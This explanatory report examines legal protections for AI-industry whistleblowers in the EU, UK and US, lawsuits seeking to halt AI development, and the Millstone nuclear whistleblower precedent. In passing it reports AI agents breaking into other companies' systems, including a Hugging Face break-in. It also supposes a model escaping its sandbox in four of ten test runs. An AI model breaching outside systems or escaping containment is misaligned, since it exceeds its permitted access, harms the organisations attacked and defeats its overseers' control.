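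In late August 2026 the Commission used its formal powers over AI models for the first time, requesting information from AI companies. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but they must have begun earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

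According to Mondaq, the Office sent two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the Office's informal dialogues. The often-repeated figure of 30 companies may therefore reflect concerns about copyright and transparency more than about dangerous models.

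The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The Commission has not said whether an insider's report helped prompt the requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed some of the incidents, so the Commission didn't need a whistleblower to learn of those.

On 11 September, a reporter asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about OpenAI's agents. He answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies to its requests, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing.

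As of December 2026, the Commission is publicly known to have used only one of the four powers, requesting information. It has not announced any formal evaluation of a model, any order to restrict or withdraw one, or any fine under these rules.

The Commission's record under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms favour their own services, suggests that it can eventually get a company to change a product. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Act. In September Google changed how it displays search results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But the fine came more than two years after the Commission opened its investigations of Google under the Act, in March 2024.

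### What the Whistleblower Directive adds

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The extension took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who used the AI Office's tool had to rely mainly on the office's promise of confidentiality, unless the reported conduct also broke a law the directive already covered, such as one on product safety.

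The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) lets an employee report to either her employer or an authority. She can also go public, under stricter conditions.

| Recipient | When she may use it | Reply due |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's internal channel, mandatory at companies with 50 or more workers | At any time | Receipt in 7 days, feedback within 3 months |
| National authority | At any time, without telling the employer first | Receipt in 7 days, feedback within 3 months, or 6 if justified |
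| The public | After an authority fails to act in time, or at once in an emergency or if an authority is unlikely to help | None |

A report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, is protected in the same way as a report to a national authority. The emergency rule could matter most just before a launch. If the Paris tester reasonably believes that the breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", she can go to a newspaper without waiting three months for an answer. But she couldn't safely assume that she would be protected if she gave the log privately to an outside safety organisation, because a private group is neither an authority nor the public.

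The directive also protects reports of breaches that are "very likely to occur", so it suits predictions like Kim's better than California's statute does. Contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers can qualify, as can someone who learns through her work about a breach at another organisation. An outside evaluator employed in the EU would therefore have a good claim to protection under the directive, but probably not under the federal bill in Congress.

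If the company dismisses the Paris tester, she only has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the company retaliated, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Under the American contributing-factor test, she would first need some evidence connecting her report to the dismissal. The directive also shields her from liability for disclosing trade secrets if she reasonably believed she had to disclose them to reveal the breach. A contract cannot take away these rights, even through a pre-dispute arbitration clause.

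### A Californian who writes to Brussels

Most people who know an American developer's newest models work in the United States. Suppose Nadia now tests AI agents at a large developer in California and discovers that the company skipped the same tests before selling an agent in Europe.

The AI Act binds Nadia's employer, and she may use the AI Office's whistleblowing tool. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) confirms that people outside the EU can report, but adds that a California employee gets no EU protection from retaliation. AIWI is a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, and it advised the Office on the tool's policies. Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive explains that protection depends on a working relationship governed by EU law, so Nadia's job in California leaves her unprotected whatever her citizenship.

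California law may not help Nadia either. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of American law, which is why the Grok Code 1 allegation cannot support Kim's main claim. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers confidential disclosures to federal, state and local officials, which probably excludes officials in Brussels. So if Nadia sends the AI Office the test log, her employer could fire and sue her, even if the log is exactly the evidence the office needs.

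She can reduce the risk by also reporting any American violation that the same facts show. For example, she could tell California's attorney general that the company broke its SB 53 framework, or tell the SEC that it made a false statement to investors. AIWI notes that reporting to the AI Office doesn't automatically forfeit the SEC's protection. But if the company fired her only for her report to the AI Office, she might still have no claim.

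Her main safeguard would be anonymity. According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all reports and need her consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. Her employer might still identify her if only five people knew about the skipped tests and the AI Office asked about them. Broad questions sent to many companies, like those of August 2026, would conceal her better.

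Nadia would be in a much stronger position if the company transferred her to Dublin on an Irish contract. The directive would then cover her even if the model, her manager and the test log all stayed in California.

The AI Act's duties mostly depend on placing a model on the European market, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. An insider might therefore foresee an incident like the Hugging Face break-in long before she could be sure that she would be protected if she reported it.

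### Too few officials and uneven national laws

In the months before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. In September the Commission had the legal power to evaluate advanced models but was still building its own secure environments for testing them.

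The AI Office has the main role in supervising the largest models, but national governments determine how well an employee can defend herself, because each member state has to write the whistleblower directive into its own law. They had until December 2021, and many were late. The EU's Court of Justice fined several of them, and the money went to the EU budget rather than to workers who had lost their jobs without protection. The court ordered Poland to pay €7 million in April 2024, plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. In March 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million, and Czechia, Hungary, Estonia and Luxembourg to pay about €5 million between them.

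By July 2025 every member state had formally adopted a whistleblower protection law, but Koivula and Koch report that the Commission had found faults in several of these laws, including in their protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also expected some states to be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. A worker dismissed in such a state could argue that Article 87 applies directly, because the AI Act is a regulation and needs no national law. Her employer could reply that Article 87 only refers to a directive, and that a directive by itself cannot impose duties on a private company. A national court would have to decide, possibly after asking the Court of Justice.

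Some governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the AI Act. The European Commission said in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that success would depend on member states naming these authorities and giving them enough resources. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide in 2025, Ireland had not designated anyone to receive disclosures about AI, although several American developers have their European headquarters there. An employee in Dublin could still report to Ireland's general disclosures commissioner.

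The EU has also postponed some of the duties that employees might report a company for breaching. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start in August 2028. Until the relevant rules start, an employee who finds that a company has done none of the risk checks they will require must look for a breach of some other law, much as she would in California.

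The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes how the Omnibus gave the AI Office new investigatory powers and authority over more systems. But providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Office may therefore receive a report about an old model that is still widely used before its provider has to meet the rules.

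### Britain protects the warning but has no AI regulator

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the EU directive does not apply. British workers rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. Parliament passed it after several disasters that staff had foreseen, including the 1987 sinking of a ferry at Zeebrugge, which killed 193 people. Employees had warned the company about ferries sailing with their bow doors open.

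The Act protects a worker who reasonably believes she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show a danger to "the health or safety of any individual". She doesn't have to identify a breach of law, and the danger doesn't have to meet SB 53's casualty threshold or the federal bill's test of a "substantial and specific danger". A DeepMind researcher who told her manager that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have a strong claim to protection, even if no law forbade releasing the model.

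If DeepMind dismissed her for the warning, an employment tribunal could award her compensation with no upper limit, but it could not delay the model's release. She could also apply within seven days for an order keeping her in her job, or at least on full pay, until the hearing.

She would have a harder time finding the right official to tell. The government keeps a list of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, who can receive disclosures about matters in their field. She could take a misuse of personal data to the Information Commissioner, or a danger from work activities to the Health and Safety Executive. No regulator on the list is responsible for advanced AI in general. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was not on the list in 2025, and ministers do not appear to have added it since.

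She can still write to the Institute, but the law then applies stricter conditions. In most cases she must either have already warned her employer or have good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up, and the tribunal must find that it was reasonable to choose the Institute. The Institute has technical experts who would understand her report, but it tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to stop a release.

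The researcher could also write to the EU AI Office, since the AI Act covers the models Google sells in Europe. British disclosure law covers breaches of foreign law, so a warning to her manager that DeepMind had skipped tests required by Article 55 could be protected in London, although the same warning might not be in San Francisco. The AI Office is not a prescribed person either, so she would be safer telling her manager first, then sending the Office the same information if nothing changed.

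## Lawsuits that ask a court to stop AI development, and what insiders add to them

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but in the United States, someone who wants that result usually has to ask a judge. Retaliation claims do not restrict what developers build or sell, but outsiders have brought other kinds of lawsuits that seek to do so, and former employees have supplied some of the evidence.

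In 2023 a group of anonymous plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products and stop their development. The freeze would have lasted until the company met several conditions, such as setting up an independent council to approve uses of its products, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. The plaintiffs dropped the case later that year. Since then, people with more money or legal authority have sought similar court orders.

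### Musk v. OpenAI and the former employees' brief

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and helped fund it. In 2024 he sued the company and Sam Altman, claiming that they had accepted his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business. His central claim was breach of charitable trust, which means failing to use donated money for the purpose the donor gave it for.

That December OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have kept a stake but lost control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). Musk asked for an injunction to block the change before trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because he had not shown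 that he would probably win. She offered him an early trial instead.

A month later, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Saunders, offered a friend-of-the-court brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to the case. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used this control to recruit them. They attached Markov's declaration about Altman's integrity. The former employees could tell the judge what managers had promised staff after Musk left in 2018, which Musk couldn't know himself. But a friend of the court can't call witnesses, demand documents or ask for an order.

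At the trial in spring 2026, people who had held more senior positions testified about how the company was run. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, described a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in a later case. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read from a private diary in which he had asked, "Financially what will take me to $1B?"

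The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May after finding that he had waited too long to sue, according to ArcaMax, a news syndicator. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether the former employees were right about it.

### The former employees' letter to two attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities, so the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could oppose the restructuring regardless of what happened to Musk's case. The consumer group Public Citizen used Musk's allegations to press California for an investigation, as it describes in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. In April 2025 more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups sent California a petition against the restructuring.

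The same month, Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and nine other former employees wrote to both attorneys general, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. Some of them supported Musk's suit, but Hedley said others were "understandably cynical" about it because Musk ran a rival company. Writing to the attorneys general let them support the same cause without helping him.

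In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and said it had discussed the matter with the offices of both attorneys general. The attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead that October. Under its terms, the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if it meets the company's risk thresholds.

This is the closest former OpenAI employees have come to changing who makes deployment decisions, but they deserve only part of the credit. Delaware's attorney general had announced a review the autumn before they wrote. The committee could already delay releases, and the agreement mainly made it harder for OpenAI to take that power away.

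### The suits of 2026

Musk wanted to control OpenAI's structure. The plaintiffs who followed him in 2026 asked courts to restrict new models directly.

| | Florida | Eight other states | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 1 June; injunction motion on 28 September | 14 October | 12 November |
| Defendants | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division |
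| Main legal basis | Consumer protection, negligence, public nuisance | Consumer protection, public nuisance | California's Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance |
| Order sought on new models | No development without independent guardrails and approval | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | No development or deployment of new advanced models |
| Last reported position | Motion pending in mid-November | No reported ruling | No reported ruling |

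A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. Lawyers have used the idea against polluters and opioid manufacturers.

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that, besides the order on new models, he wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting its safety. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September because she lacked jurisdiction over the state-law claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

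The narrower requests are more likely to be granted than the ban on development. The statute Uthmeier relies on provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and an order is unlikely to reach beyond Florida, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. OpenAI could obey a ban limited to Florida by training its models elsewhere, as it mostly does already.

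Seven Republican attorneys general and one Democrat, Arizona's, each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they mainly want changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, along with penalties and damages.

The nonprofits have asked for the broadest order. They also want to stop models from training their successors, according to Hayes in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI*. But they aren't asking the companies to shut down existing chatbots, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

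No court is publicly known to have granted any of these orders. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, but it announced the pause three days before Florida filed its motion. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra five days after the nonprofits sued.

### What a plaintiff must show for an early injunction

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won court-ordered limits on the US Navy's sonar training off California because the sonar could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits. It held that a plaintiff seeking such an order must show that she will probably win the case, that irreparable harm is probable, not merely possible, without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order serves the public interest.

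*Winter* governs federal courts, but the 2026 plaintiffs are in state courts, where governments can often get injunctions more easily. Florida's lawyers argue that their attorney general needs to show only a "clear legal right" to relief, and that he can do so by proving he will probably win. In California, local governments can get a presumption that the nonprofits can't. The state's Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that when a local government enforces a law that provides for injunctions and will probably win, courts presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant.

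Judges have issued early injunctions against OpenAI in disputes over names. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company Cameo stopped OpenAI from using that word in its video generator. Another company, IYO, obtained a temporary order over the name "io" by showing that OpenAI and its partner had a working, competing prototype, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit*. Each plaintiff had a specific right, and OpenAI could comply by choosing another name.

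A developer asking for an injunction needs similarly specific evidence. xAI tried to stop California from enforcing a law on disclosing training data and lost in March 2026. The judge criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). OpenAI could make the same criticism of a plaintiff who predicts a catastrophe without identifying the model that would cause it.

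Early injunctions also usually require a bond, money that compensates the defendant if the judge later decides the order was wrong. If delaying a model for three months would cost a developer $1 billion, few nonprofits could guarantee even a small part of that. California exempts public entities from the bond, and Florida judges can excuse the state from it. Avoiding the bond may be an attorney general's greatest practical advantage over a private plaintiff.

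### Who has standing to sue

Before a court considers any of this, the plaintiff must have standing, a personal stake in the dispute that the law recognises. In federal court, she must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court required that a future injury be "certainly impending", or in some cases that there be a substantial risk of it. An attorney general who enforces a state statute in state court doesn't have to show a personal injury.

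The Unfair Competition Law requires plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The four nonprofits say they meet this requirement because they had to move money and staff from other projects to deal with "near-daily crises" caused by AI models. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' group that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view the next year, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, so the nonprofits have a good reason to prefer a state court.

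An employee would have a harder time bringing such a suit. Suppose Nadia tests agents at a large developer in California, and the company's next model breaks out of its sandbox in four of ten runs. She still has her job and salary, so she has lost no money or property. To sue under nuisance law, a private person must have suffered a special injury, different from the public's, and a danger to everyone doesn't qualify. If the company fired her, she could sue only over her job.

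Her shares might also let her sue. Delaware lets shareholders sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh a public benefit corporation's purpose against profit. They normally need 2% of the shares, worth $25 billion at OpenAI's reported $1.25 trillion valuation. But at a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so once it is listed, one of its long-serving researchers might be able to bring such a suit alone.

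Nadia would probably lose. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Her best chance would be evidence that managers had hidden the four escapes from the board, because the board's decision would then be hard to call informed. Even then, a judge might send the question back to the board before considering an order against the release.

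### Turning insiders' knowledge into evidence

Employees are much more useful as witnesses in cases that others have standing to bring. Most of the public evidence so far is about what executives believed. The nonprofits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster, according to CBS News. These remarks show that the companies took the risk seriously, but not what the next model will do. Nadia would identify a particular model and how often it escaped in a declaration, or sworn written statement.

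Florida's lawyers have drawn heavily on insiders to argue that OpenAI knew about problems it didn't disclose to users. They allege that in December 2022 Altman told the board a safety panel had approved GPT-4 features, some of which it had not approved. They also allege that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI, but gave it 1–2%, mostly on old machines. When safety staff asked for more time to test GPT-4o, Altman allegedly overruled them, and the company finished the evaluation in a week.

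Much of this comes from a New Yorker article based on more than 100 interviews. Courts generally don't accept an out-of-court statement as proof that it is true, so Florida will need witnesses or documents. Federal and Florida courts can, however, accept an employee's statement as proof against her company if she made it about her own work while still employed there. Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team when he emailed the board that the company was "going off the rails on its mission", so a judge could admit the email against OpenAI. Florida also quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He no longer worked at OpenAI by then, so Florida would probably have to call him as a witness.

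A lawyer can also use a written warning just to show that managers received it, without proving that it was correct. Showing this can be enough for a claim that the company deceived its customers. An injunction against the next model also requires convincing the judge that the danger is real.

Musk's failed suit produced some of the best evidence in Florida's complaint. His lawyers could question witnesses under oath, and within weeks of the verdict Florida was quoting McCauley's testimony, Brockman's diary and a deposition of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. As in the pay-equity campaign that McCann studied, a losing case was still useful to other people. But the suit exposed the problem slowly, since McCauley was describing events of 2023 to a jury in 2026.

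Confidentiality agreements delay insiders' evidence more than they prevent it. If Nadia volunteers a declaration containing test results, her employer may sue her for breach of contract. Federal trade-secret immunity would cover her if she filed the declaration under seal, but it doesn't clearly protect her from a contract claim. If a lawyer in the case subpoenas her for testimony or documents, a private contract doesn't excuse her from complying. Many contracts expressly allow compelled disclosure if the employee notifies the company first.

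The company can then ask the judge to limit who sees the material, often to the lawyers and their experts, and can withhold confidential legal advice. California law protects Nadia from punishment for taking time off to testify under a subpoena. But she can't issue the subpoena herself, so the nonprofits' lawyers have to know that she is worth questioning. She could safely tell them that she works on safety tests if her employer already lists her in published research. Ethics rules may stop them from interviewing her privately while she works for a company they are suing, so former employees are likely to be easier to approach.

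### Objections to letting a judge decide

OpenAI can point out that most of the harm alleged in these lawsuits hasn't happened. The states partly answer this by citing incidents that have happened, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. One of the eight complaints describes irreparable harm that includes deaths, cyberattacks and a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Deaths and cyberattacks are much easier to prove than a threat of collapse. But past cyberattacks by one company's agents are weak grounds for stopping every new model at five companies, including models with better safeguards.

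Judges are also poorly placed to evaluate a model. Florida avoids some of this difficulty by asking for an independent third party to approve new models, though someone would still have to choose that party and set its standard. The eight states' phrase "aligned with human values" would be even harder to enforce, since researchers have no agreed test for it and an injunction must clearly specify what the defendant may not do. An order to complete a named test before release would be more practical, and an insider could help draft it because she knows which tests the company can run and which it skipped.

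OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence in suits over the Florida State shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow disputes that defence. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's arguments that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable for criminal use of factual information. In 2025 another federal judge in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, declined to hold at an early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. An order about training or security would interfere with speech less directly than one about what a chatbot may tell its users, but a ban on releasing a model could raise both issues.

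The strongest objection to these lawsuits is that elected legislatures should decide whether to slow a whole industry. When a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of his state until it was safer, OpenAI argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. President Trump's December 2025 order likewise called for one national standard instead of "50 discordant state ones", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

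The plaintiffs can reply that legislatures wrote the consumer protection laws behind these suits broadly so that courts could deal with new practices. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that the Unfair Competition Law can't override a legislature's decision to permit something. SB 53 regulates advanced models without expressly permitting their release, so it probably doesn't block the nonprofits' suit. A judge may still hesitate to ban what the legislature chose to regulate through published frameworks and fines.

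Altman and other executives have weakened this defence by asking governments to act. Florida's lawyers wrote that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". A company can consistently support rules for everyone and oppose an order that would let its rivals continue. This objection is weaker against the nonprofits than against Florida, because the nonprofits sued five developers at once.

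### An antitrust suit against slowing down

In contrast, four AI chatbot subscribers sued in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division made the agreement illegally and that it would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their main evidence is that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed that day.

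The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global slowdown. The employees wanted to reduce a danger, but lawyers are now using their statement as evidence of a conspiracy. This evidence is weak because antitrust law generally protects people who jointly ask the government for regulation, and the subscribers say they don't object to such requests. An employee also can't commit her company to an agreement just by signing a public statement. But a company's lawyers might cite the case when they advise staff not to sign similar statements.

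The subscribers have a stronger argument if the companies did agree among themselves. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that jointly delayed their models for safety would have the same problem unless Congress gave them an exemption.

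The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own. A developer that delays a model because its own tester found a fault therefore faces little risk from this lawsuit. The risk would be greater if the developer first asked competitors to delay their models too.

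## Millstone, a petition to the nuclear regulator and the shutdown that followed

In the nuclear industry in the 1990s, a long shutdown followed an employee's legal complaint, though the complaint went to a regulator instead of a court. George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, to suspend the licence of a reactor he worked on. Within eight months of the petition, all three reactors at the site had shut down, and one never ran again. But the NRC never formally suspended the licence, and many of the faults that kept the reactors shut were not in his petition.

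### Hot fuel in the cooling pool

Galatis worked for Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone station at Waterford. The company regularly shut down its oldest reactor, Millstone 1, to replace fuel, and workers moved the used fuel into a pool of water. Used fuel keeps giving off heat, but less each day, so the pool is easier to cool if workers wait before moving it.

The plant's safety analysis, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relied on in licensing it, covered two situations. Normally, workers would wait 150 hours and then move a third of the fuel. In an "abnormal" or "emergency" case, they would wait 250 hours and then move all of it, and a second cooling system would help. In practice, the company usually moved all the fuel without waiting the 250 hours. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), the company moved full loads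 too early in ten refuellings up to 1991, and in seven of those it started before even 150 hours had passed. Time's *Nuclear Warriors* reports that Galatis later found logs showing a wait of only 65 hours. According to Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness*, waiting would have added about two weeks to a shutdown, and replacement power cost $500,000 a day. The company therefore saved about $7 million each time.

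In March 1992 Galatis noticed that the company had never properly analysed what would happen if the main cooling system failed with all the fuel in the pool. He thought the water might boil.

### Three years of objections

Galatis's supervisors denied the problem for 18 months. They hired a consulting firm, Holtec, which agreed with him and later warned that the pool could reach 216°F, just above boiling point. A second firm also agreed. Time reports that the company then brought in a retired NRC official, who at first questioned Galatis's motives but eventually suggested that the company reward him. The vice president in charge of nuclear engineering still considered the calculations too cautious and called the dispute a legitimate difference of professional opinion.

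In October 1993 the company told the NRC that the pool might have exceeded its temperature limit in the past, but it described a hypothetical case and left out the dates of at least seven early transfers. The NRC recorded a minor violation. In 1999 the NRC wrote that it would have acted more severely if it had known the full extent, and an employee with access to the logs could have given it that information.

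Galatis went to the NRC himself in April 1994, waited months, then filed his allegations again. An NRC investigator discussed them with the company, a breach of confidentiality that the agency called "inadvertent". NRC officials had known about the full loads since at least 1987, according to Time. Shirley Jackson, the agency's chair, summarised the findings of its internal inspector general in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman (Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1995)). Regional staff had known about the practice but said they hadn't realised it conflicted with the safety analysis, and headquarters staff had missed opportunities to check. The inspector general found no evidence of a conspiracy.

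Two engineers who had reported a fuel-pool problem at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania got a much weaker response. They went to the NRC and to members of Congress, and in 1993 the agency sent a notice to the operators of 35 reactors of the same design, including Millstone 1, but did not require them to act.

### The petition of August 1995

On 28 July 1995 the company asked the NRC to amend its licence so that moving all the fuel would count as normal. The application included cooling improvements that Galatis had wanted for three years. He helped write the application, then drew up a petition against it with Ernest Hadley, a lawyer who had represented another Millstone whistleblower. They filed the petition on 21 August with We the People, a citizens' group that supported nuclear whistleblowers.

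They used section 2.206 of the NRC's rules, under which anyone may ask the agency to suspend, change or revoke a licence. The responsible official must then start a proceeding or explain in writing why not. Galatis could file without first losing his job or showing that the plant had injured him, which a court might have required. He asked the NRC to suspend the licence until 60 days after the plant complied with its terms, revoke the licence in the meantime, analyse an accident in which the pool lost all its water, and penalise the company for false statements. He also asked the NRC to reject the amendment.

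The NRC took two months to reply that the amendment was outside the scope of section 2.206. On 9 November it approved the amendment with new safeguards, and by 19 November the company had finished the fuel transfer Galatis was protesting, while inspectors watched.

By then newspapers across New England had covered the petition, and members of Congress were asking about the plant. The inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had opened an inquiry, and he presented his preliminary findings at a public meeting near the site on 5 December. Eight days later the NRC told the company to describe under oath how it would keep the reactor within its licence, and said it would use the answer to decide whether to suspend, modify or revoke that licence (Taylor, 1996, *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*). The inspector general told Time that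 "the agency completely failed", and the NRC lists his report of 21 December as *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate*.

Time put Galatis on its cover on 4 March 1996, after all of these events. Local newspapers, Congress and the inspector general therefore deserve more credit than the Time article for the NRC's change of attitude.

### Why the reactors stayed shut

Millstone 1 was already off for refuelling when the NRC demanded the sworn answer. The company had to show that it was ready to restart the reactor, so the agency did not have to order a shutdown. About 100 of the company's engineers reviewed the plant and found more than 5,000 items to deal with before the restart, Time reports. In January 1996 the NRC put all three reactors on its watch list. Over the next two months the company shut the other two because of separate equipment problems.

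The NRC then moved the station to the strictest category on the list, so none of the reactors could restart without a vote of the commissioners who head the agency. In August 1996 it also ordered that independent engineers check whether each reactor matched its design and licence. In October it ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns without retaliation, and to have an outside body oversee it. The company had to submit that plan before any restart, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997). Managers' treatment of whistleblowers thus became one of the conditions for running a reactor, which no verdict in a retaliation case could have achieved.

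Millstone 3 reopened in July 1998 and Millstone 2 in 1999. The company retired Millstone 1 for economic reasons. By then the repairs had cost at least $1 billion.

The petition was only part of the cause of the shutdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issuance of Final Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1999) says the follow-up to Galatis's concerns "led, in part," to the discovery of much wider failures to keep the plants as designed. Employees had been filing complaints about Millstone since the late 1980s, and a special inspection in 1996 found uncontrolled design changes at the two newer reactors. Galatis probably kept Millstone 1 from restarting on schedule and made the NRC look harder at the other two reactors, which stayed shut because of what it found there.

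The NRC also rejected his main charge, deciding that the licence did not forbid routinely moving all the fuel. The NRC encouraged this practice because it reduces some risks during a shutdown. The company's violation was moving the fuel too early without analysing the effects. The pool had never exceeded its temperature limit, but Galatis had identified a real weakness, because in most of those refuellings the fuel gave off more heat than the pool's own cooling system could have removed alone. His complaint also led the NRC to review every American plant, and it found that fifteen reactors at nine sites had to change their practices or the documents behind their licences (Nuclear Regulatory Commission).

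### The penalties and Galatis's career

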